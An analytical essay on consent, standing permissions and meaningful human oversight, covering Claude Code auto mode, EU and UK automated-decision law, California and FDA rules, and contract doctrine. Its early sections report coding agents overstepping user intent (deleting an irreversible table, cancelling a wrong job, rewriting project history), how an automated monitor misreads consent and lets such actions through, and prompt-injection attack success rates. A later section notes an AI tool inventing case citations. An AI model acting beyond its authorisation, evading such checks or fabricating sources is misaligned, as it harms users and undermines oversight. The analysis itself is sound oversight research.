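In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that a group of Cigna plan members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. The schedule proposed in August would give Cigna until January 2027 to oppose a class action and the plaintiffs until March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the court is still far from deciding whose account of the doctors' work is true.

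### Rules that let a coding agent run commands

A person who gives standing permission approves actions in advance, as a bank customer does when authorizing future payments. Users of Claude Code can write an *allow-rule*, a line in a settings file that names commands the agent may run without asking. They can also click "don't ask again" on a permission prompt, or use a bypass mode that turns the prompts off.

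Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The 62% figure combines two very different acts, because turning off the prompts for one sort of command permits far less than turning them all off.

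Anthropic found rules allowing any shell command in 5% of cases, and rules allowing anything run by an interpreter (a program, such as Python, that runs code) in another 43%. A Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic regards the second type as practically equivalent to the first. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with almost no limit.

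Users who let an agent run Python commands probably don't all mean to allow nearly anything. A user may be thinking of the tests the agent runs every few minutes. The permission is explicit, and "Python commands" and "nearly anything" both accurately describe what it covers. O'Neill's account of consent predicts that someone can accept the first description without accepting the second.

### How an automated check infers what the user authorised

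Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. In the early version that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without the check. It can also run commands covered by a narrow allow-rule without it, but auto mode suspends broad rules, including those for interpreters.

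A language model acts as a classifier and decides whether to block the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

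Under the classifier's instructions, an action is authorised only if the user asked for it or later approved it. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as an order. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Under the rule, the classifier should block this, because the user may have meant a different job.

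Suppose the employee has told the agent to fix the booking searches. Deleting the old table is the agent's own idea and can't be undone, so the classifier should block it. The agent then has to find another way or ask the employee. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to asking for approval. If nobody is there to ask, it shuts the session down.

The rule is harder to apply when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so the user appears to have authorized everything it does. Anthropic therefore runs the check at handover, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose the task.

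Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check let about nine (17%) through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

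Careful reasoning seems to have made this worse. The fast pass alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second pass reduced those false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through. A check that looks harder for signs of consent will also find more that aren't there. Anthropic had not found a rewording of the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

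Authority can also come from the wrong person, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded with the comparable Auto-review mode on. Anthropic also reports that with each company's checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. So the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, and OpenAI's check prevented far more attacks on this test than Anthropic's did. OpenAI has since released a new version.

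### From consenting to acts to consenting to a policy

Under auto mode, the user no longer consents to each command, but at most to a policy for deciding which commands run. Anthropic writes the fixed part of that policy, including the rules for interpreting the user's intent. Users start with more than 20 default rules and can change which places the check treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. The check is designed to block some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user agrees to them. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

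Many users will have accepted this policy by silence. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users receive a notice, and in Claude Code they can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. Their silence meets Simmons's conditions better than a Patriot crew's did, because objecting is easy and carries no penalty. It is less certain that they know what they are accepting, since someone can easily understand "an automated check reviews actions" without knowing how the check treats "clean up the PR".

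At work, someone else may have accepted the policy. Administrators can set auto mode for a whole organisation, and Anthropic describes one customer, Garner Health, that did so for all 550 of its employees. An employer can reasonably make this decision about its own data. But if the agent deletes a table, the employee using it chose neither the deletion nor the rule that allowed it.

### Whether people judge policies better than prompts

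People seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single prompt, so supporters of standing permission can argue that people may also judge a policy better. A person can also write a policy at a quiet moment, show it to a colleague and try it out, none of which is practical for the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

The allow-rules are evidence against this. They are policies, and a great many users wrote them with almost no limits. These users might have judged better in other circumstances, since people who write a rule to make the prompts stop are not calmly deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. Still, Anthropic evidently does not trust these policies, because auto mode sets aside the broadest ones and relies on a model's reading of what the user wanted. That is probably safer, but it replaces the user's written words with an inference about consent.

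Nobody can foresee everything a rule will allow, and small risks add up as a permission covers more actions. If one action in 1,000 goes beyond what the user would accept, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 300 is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A check that stopped 83% of them, as Anthropic's did in the test of 52, would reduce this to about 5%. Across thousands of users, many would still get a result they never agreed to.

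People do not need to foresee an agent's commands if they can say which effects they would refuse. A hotel receptionist may not know Python but knows that the hotel must not lose its bookings. A permission to "change anything you can restore within a day" is easier to judge than a list of program names, and it still applies when the agent finds a new method. Someone still has to work out which actions have those effects, and an automated check may get this wrong. The agent could help by showing what a proposed rule would have allowed over the past month, and by letting the permission expire. A fairly simple experiment could test whether people would then write better rules.

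Some losses are serious enough to justify asking the person again, even when a standing permission covers the action. For example, permission given last month to change the booking database is a weak basis for permanently deleting one of its tables.

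## Legal tests for whether a human made the decision

When an official approves a machine's proposal about somebody else's benefits, loan or job, the person affected has chosen nothing, whereas an employee who approves a bad database repair mostly harms their own employer. Several laws give people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them, so an organisation can avoid the duties that come with those rights by having an employee click to approve the decision. Legislators, regulators and courts have therefore had to settle when that approval counts as a human decision.

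Suppose a city housing office uses software that ranks three decisions on each claim for housing benefit: refuse, pay a reduced amount, or pay in full. A hurried official picks the top-ranked decision on nearly every claim within ten seconds, while a careful official reads the applicant's file first and usually agrees with the ranking. Their logged selections are much the same, but the two would get different results under most of the tests below.

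### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing benefit does.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated this as a prohibition in principle, so the applicant does not have to invoke it. The three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

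The third exception requires the applicant's explicit consent. An applicant who merely continues past a notice about automated decisions has not given that consent. The official's choice cannot supply it, but may mean that the article does not apply. If the official made the decision, it was not based "solely" on automated processing, and the office needs none of the exceptions.

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's summary for the public, describes processing as automated where it takes place "without human intervention". The hurried official did intervene, if only for ten seconds, so on a literal reading of "solely" the decision would not be solely automated.

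### Guidance against token involvement

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities in the EU, rejected the literal reading in guidelines it revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

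Human involvement counts only if the organisation ensures that the oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.

The hurried official would probably fail this test because, despite having full authority to depart from the ranking, the official considered only what was on the screen. The careful official would probably pass, because the guidelines do not require anyone to disagree with the machine. They do require "actual influence", which is hard to apply to someone who nearly always agrees. The sensible reading is that the careful official has influence because he or she would have departed from a mistaken ranking. An outsider can't see that in a list of decisions that all match the software.

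Authority is also harder to assess when the machine supplies the options. Suppose the right answer is to pay in full and backdate the payment by three months, but the software doesn't offer it. An official who can only choose among the three ranked decisions has authority to change the result only to another that the software proposed. The guidelines refer to changing the decision but do not mention who composed the choices. To have real authority, the official would need an option outside the list, such as a way to write a different decision.

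The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that their role had been little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the decisions. Placing the burden of proof on the company matters because an applicant or driver cannot find out what happened on the reviewer's screen.

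### SCHUFA and decisions that draw strongly on a score

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

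OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who declined to act. OQ then sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023, the judges answered yes. They divided Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold:

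1. There is a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected people significantly.

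The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have to explain it but generally could not, because it lacked the information. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works. It also means that SCHUFA may produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions.

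Under the 2018 guidelines, a regulator looks at the reviewer's work. In SCHUFA, the judges looked instead at how far the final result depended on the score, and the bank employee's conduct hardly mattered. If a bank receives 1,000 low scores and refuses 980 of those loans, the figures are the same whether employees refused automatically or read every file and found the score right 98% of the time. The score can therefore count as the decision even if an employee reviewed the case carefully.

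That is easier to defend from OQ's side, though it may seem unfair to the bank. OQ could not see whether anyone had read her file, and she needed an explanation of the score either way. The judgment's factual basis is weaker. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges took the word "strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's description. They did not say what share of refusals would be enough. "Almost all" qualifies, but a lender that overrules the score in one case out of five might reasonably argue that it does not draw strongly on the score.

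For the housing office, much depends on who produces the ranking. If an outside company ranks the three decisions and officials nearly always take the first, the ranking looks very much like SCHUFA's score. The company would then be making automated decisions about applicants, however carefully the officials worked. If the office runs the software itself, the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker, because the office has the information and can explain the ranking. A court might still treat the ranking as the decision, since the judges' broad reading of "decision" does not depend on a second company being involved. But it could more simply decide whether the official was really involved.

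### The EU's pending reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The current text begins with a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The draft instead lists the cases in which an organisation may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

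Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted the change in structure. EDRi welcomed a first compromise text that appeared to drop it, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions, and still words the provision as a right.

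The April text clarifies the exception for contracts. Under recital 38, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could therefore automate a loan decision without showing that its employees could not have made it. The change would make automated decisions easier to justify, but not easier to pass off as human decisions.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). A draft report published in Parliament in June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data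 Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the present Article 22 applies, along with the guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that it has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, and they took effect on 5 February 2026.

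Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Parliament has written into law a standard that previously appeared only in guidance.

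The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations what does and does not qualify. Such regulations could give officials clearer instructions than occasional court rulings, but a government could also use them to approve cursory review in its own departments.

*What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the older British version of Article 22. Under that article, the ICO asked whether a human reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it, or simply applies what the system has decided. In its separate guidance on artificial intelligence, the ICO added that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider other relevant factors. Both documents are useful evidence of what "meaningful" might require under the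 new law, but they do not settle it because the ICO wrote them for the earlier one.

By those standards, the careful official's involvement is meaningful but the hurried official's is not. Ranking benefit claims probably relies on profiling, which would lead a regulator to examine both officials' involvement more closely.

However, failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The new articles generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive information such as health data. The housing office would have to tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It would not usually need a contract, a special law or the applicant's explicit consent. An office that admits its officials add nothing can therefore continue if it offers these safeguards. This weakens the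 applicant's protection, but it also gives the office less reason to pretend that its officials make the decisions.

### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the human must meet three requirements:

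1. They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a city office. A private landlord's letting manager would be in the same position as the housing official if software ranked three responses to each applicant: refuse, accept with a larger deposit, or accept. Housing is one of the areas where the rules treat decisions as significant.

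A manager who picks "refuse" in ten seconds fails the second requirement, even if they understand the ranking and may overrule it. A manager who studies the ranking and the applicant's references but needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the ranking may fail the third. If the manager fails any requirement, the landlord is using automated decision-making technology. The landlord must then notify applicants beforehand, give them information on request, and let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as the one for businesses that let applicants appeal to a human.

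Of these tests, this one is the most precise about what the person has to do. Like Singh's criteria for consent, it combines understanding, attention and power, but it limits them to facts about the reviewer's work that an investigator could check. A manager who looks only at the ranking cannot meet the second requirement, but the rules do not specify how long the analysis should take or how the landlord should prove that it happened.

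An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The regulator dropped this provision during 2025. The rules therefore do not cover a decision by a letting manager who reads everything but gives the ranking most of the weight. In the EU, the ranking could still count as the decision if the manager's choices drew strongly enough on it.

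### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The tests so far determine whether a decision counts as automated. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, instead requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so Article 14 would apply to the housing office's ranking.

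A developer must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, especially where the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output";
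- intervene or stop the system safely.

The fourth ability comes closest to the outside option, because an official who can disregard the ranking need not choose from it. If the screen let the official record only one of the three ranked decisions, the developer would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. It is harder to tell what would satisfy the requirement for the second ability. A warning on the screen about automation bias might satisfy an inspector, but warnings did little to help people who wrote with a biased assistant in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

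The hurried official's conduct does not by itself put the developer in breach. Article 14 is about what the system makes possible, and this official could have rejected the ranking. Article 26 separately requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who must clear hundreds of claims a day arguably lacks the support. But the Act does not invalidate the refusal of benefit on the ground that the official barely looked at it.

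Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example from a camera image. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, or if both find the same faces hard to tell apart.

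None of these duties binds the housing office's supplier yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of its omnibus package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including software for benefits, hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

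### Lists and single answers in American medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in considering the number of options a person sees. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so is exempt from the FDA's device requirements, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, it must work with medical information, it must support or provide recommendations to a professional, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

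The FDA interpreted these conditions in guidance issued in September 2022. Software could stay outside the device rules if it gave a doctor a list of options, even a ranked one, but not if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA considered automation bias more likely when a program presents a single answer and when the doctor has little time.

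Suppose a program ranks three drugs for a patient with high blood pressure and shows the guidelines and patient data behind the ranking. Under the 2022 guidance, the program could qualify as a non-device. It could still qualify if a hurried doctor always prescribed the first drug, because the FDA looks at what the maker intends the software to do.

Some evidence supports the FDA's worry about single answers. In the study by Layton and colleagues, pilots who saw a finished route mostly stopped looking for others. But three ranked answers may not solve the problem, since people may treat the first as the recommendation and ignore the rest. A developer who wanted to avoid the device rules could also pad the list with two drugs that no doctor would choose.

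The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The 2016 law itself has not changed. Urgent decisions remain a problem for developers, because a doctor who must act within minutes can't independently review the basis for a recommendation.

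The revision removes the incentive to pad a list, which makes the output more honest when only one treatment is suitable. It also gives more weight to the developer's view of what is appropriate. A list of three options shows a doctor that there are alternatives, but a doctor who sees a single drug must rely on the explanation to find out why the program left out the rest. The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation therefore matters more than it did before.

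### The criticism that these rules produce paperwork

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

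He also objects that requiring oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the government can point to the human as the safeguard. This objection would hold even if every official tried hard. When something goes wrong, attention shifts from those who chose the software to the official who clicked. In the housing office, a manager could introduce a poor ranking system, set a target that leaves ten seconds per claim, and still record that a trained official made every decision.

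In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers too often add a human to a system without saying what the human is for. They describe nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking the blame. An official who is there to correct errors needs time, information and practice. One who is there for the applicant's dignity needs to listen to the applicant, and may not need technical knowledge of the software. Someone who is there to take the blame only needs to be identifiable and have access to the system.

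Crootof and colleagues also warn that a human and a machine working together can have the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths, and that handing work back and forth can create new weaknesses. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people, software and working conditions.

This criticism applies to most of the tests above. An office can easily produce documents to show authority, competence and awareness of bias, and an inspector who sees only documents cannot tell a hurried official from a careful one. The table lists what an office might file for each element and what would be better evidence.

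| What the tests require | What an office could file | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | A job description | Whether officials can record a decision the software did not offer, and what happens to those who do |
| Competence to interpret the output | A training certificate | Whether officials can explain in sampled cases why the ranking came out as it did |
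| Review of other relevant information | A ticked box | Whether the official opened the file before picking, and how long they had |
| Awareness of automation bias | A slide in a course | The share of deliberately wrong rankings that officials reject |

The test in the last row can be measured. Suppose the office plants 40 wrong rankings among test claims that affect no real applicant, and an official rejects two of them. The estimated detection rate is 5%, and the true rate is unlikely to be above about 17%. No certificate could outweigh that result. Green proposes a similar check at the level of policy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its officials can carry out the planned oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence.

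Green's evidence does not show that oversight is always useless, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often. Under his proposal, an agency with workers like those could show that their review works. An agency without such evidence would have to change the job or do without the algorithm.

The best reply to the critics is that without the tests, an organisation could escape Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each automated decision. The Amsterdam court's ruling against Uber shows that judges can look beyond the paperwork to how a decision was actually made, as the American judge in the Cigna case was also prepared to do. Even if some organisations evade the tests on paper, the tests can still stop others, and they give the affected person something to argue in court.

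This reply depends on regulators and judges who are willing to investigate, but most applicants will never sue, and an inspector can sample only a few offices. Lawmakers could instead reduce what an organisation gains by adding a token human. Article 86 of the AI Act does this in part by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions. The right covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. Because the article does not require the decision to be based "solely" on that output, the applicant would have this right against the housing office whether the official took ten seconds or an hour.

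If people had the same rights to contest a decision and have it properly reviewed whether or not a human made it, the office would gain little by exaggerating its officials' role. It could then use officials only where they improve decisions. This rule would cost more, because every refused applicant could ask for a review, including those whose files an official had already read carefully. It would also leave open whether some decisions, such as taking a child into care, should ever rest on a machine's output alone. For those decisions, the law still needs a test of whether a human decided, and California's three requirements, with proof from planted cases, would be a reasonable place to start.

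## When a selection binds a person who did not examine it

A regulator assessing the hurried housing official would consider what the official did beyond clicking. Under contract law, however, the click is usually enough to bind the person. A hotel manager who presses "Place order" without reading the page has normally bought whatever the page described. The supplier can see the order but not how closely the manager examined it.

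### Why outward conduct counts

Under the *objective theory* of contract, people have agreed to whatever a reasonable person would take their words and conduct to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm for $50,000, and both signed it. He later said that he had been drinking and that the offer was a joke. The court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably believed the offer was serious.

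Under the *duty to read*, a contract generally binds someone who signs it without reading it, unless the other side committed fraud or something similar. If not reading were an excuse, people could wait to see whether a bargain turned out well before deciding whether to be bound by it, and those who read their contracts would be worse off than those who didn't.

A court can enforce an unread contract without finding that the signer approved its terms. It only has to decide who should bear the loss from a misunderstanding, and a good candidate is whoever could most easily have prevented it. Sometimes that is the company that designed the screen. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who clicked a button to download free software had not agreed to licence terms they could have seen only by scrolling further down the page. Some American courts also refuse to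 enforce a standard term if the company that wrote it had reason to believe that customers who knew about the term would have rejected the deal.

### Contracts with programs, and the right to undo a slip

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, applies this approach to software. Under Section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the programs' actions. A person can also form a contract with a program by taking an action they are free to refuse, if they know or have reason to know that the action will make the program complete the deal.

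Simmons's first condition for tacit consent requires actual knowledge, but under Section 14 having reason to know is enough. A shopper who presses "Buy now" expecting to see the delivery charges before the order is placed does not meet Simmons's condition, but has probably made a contract.

Section 10 gives some protection against slips. Suppose someone who wants 10 towels types 100, and the seller's website ships them without showing an order summary. The buyer can undo the order by promptly telling the seller about the mistake and taking reasonable steps to return the towels, as long as the buyer has not used them. The Arizona Legislature's enactment, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, limits this right to cases where the seller's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Maine Legislature's enactment, *§9410. Effect of change or error*, forbids varying the right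 by agreement, so sellers cannot remove it in their terms and conditions.

A seller can, however, prevent the buyer from gaining a right to undo the order by adding a page that shows the order above a "Confirm" button. The page gives an attentive buyer a real chance to spot the extra zero, but a buyer who confirms without looking can't undo the order. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a similar chance to catch dangerous commands, and they approved most of them.

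Section 10 also covers only an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's program. If the buyer's own AI agent orders 100 towels by mistake, the buyer did not make the error, so the outcome depends on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. That law tends to help a mistaken buyer only if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

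### Unexpected orders under the UN model law

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. That party cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

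Countries that find this too harsh can add the optional Article 8. Suppose a purchasing agent at a twelve-room hotel orders 10,000 towels. Under Article 8, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A local supplier who has delivered 50 towels every spring would probably lose the sale, while a distant wholesaler that knew nothing about the hotel would probably keep it.

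Article 8 is harder to apply when the supplier also uses software and no person at the supplier saw the order. The case depends on what the supplier could reasonably be expected to have known, which might include anything an ordinary check for unusual orders would have caught.

The model law's attribution rule applies only between the two parties to the contract. If the hotel has to pay for 10,000 towels, Article 7 does not determine whether the hotel can recover the money from the company that built its purchasing agent.

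### European model rules for digital assistants

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, adopted its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in April 2025. The rules cover programs that make contracts for consumers. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier of an assistant to build in either a confirmation model (management by consent) or an objection model (management by exception), or to let consumers opt out entirely. An assistant that buys unless the consumer objects would therefore be acceptable.

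Article 22 partly compensates for this by limiting how far the consumer must answer for an assistant that departs from reasonable expectations. At the institute's webinar, law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this is fair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions could hold back innovation.

Tang's concern is serious, because a trader who loses the sale had even less influence over the assistant than the consumer did. The assistant's supplier could have tested it and is better placed than either to bear the loss. The institute's rules cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so a trader might be able to recover from the supplier. All of this is still a proposal. The institute is also drafting model contract terms on the subject with UNCITRAL, in a project due to run until March 2027, and companies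 could adopt those terms without waiting for legislation.

### Keeping the result of an unrequested step

People can also become bound by later ratifying an act that somebody did for them without authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, a person can ratify an act by words or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. The act then has the same effect as if the person had authorised it from the start.

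Suppose the employee with the faulty booking searches asks the coding agent to fix them, and the agent also signs the company up for a search service costing $40 a month. The employee reads the confirmation email, has authority to approve such spending, and uses the service for three months. The employee has probably ratified the subscription for the company, and could not keep the service while refusing to pay, because ratification must cover the whole transaction.

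The result changes if the employee notices only that searches have become faster. Ratification generally doesn't bind a person who didn't know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them, so enjoying faster searches is not consent to a subscription the employee has never heard of. But someone who sees an unexplained $40 charge and decides not to ask may have accepted the risk of not knowing what it was for.

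These rules apply to software only by analogy, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. A court might reach the same result by treating the subscription as the company's own act, or by finding that the company accepted the subscription by using the service.

The deleted table is a harder case. The employee who picked C has kept using the new table. If the employee doesn't know that the agent deleted the old one, using the new one doesn't ratify the deletion. If the employee finds out and still uses the new table, that is weak evidence of consent, because the employee can't go back to the old one. Similarly, a homeowner whose painter chose the wrong colour does not approve the colour by continuing to live in the house.

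Keeping a result is better evidence of consent when the person could have given it up. An agent could list the steps it took beyond the request, with "Keep" and "Undo" beside each one. If an employee knew about the deletion and could restore the table but chose "Keep", they would come much closer to ratifying the deletion.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer who signs a court filing under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Judges and opponents rely on this certification because they could not do their jobs if they had to assume that any case cited in a filing might not exist.

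In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers used his firm's AI tool to help draft a filing, and eight of the nine cases the filing cited did not exist. Two colleagues' signatures were also on the filing, although neither had read it. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge fined the other two $1,000 each, because a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it.

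Under contract law, a buyer who does not read a contract has done nothing wrong but still owes what it requires. Unlike that buyer, the two colleagues breached a duty by not reading. They would have breached it even if every case had been real, though probably nobody would have noticed.

A lawyer's duty to check cases is reasonable because any lawyer can look one up in a few minutes. A similar duty would be unfair to a hotel receptionist who had to certify database repairs without any means of checking them.

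### Recording consent to an agent's purchase

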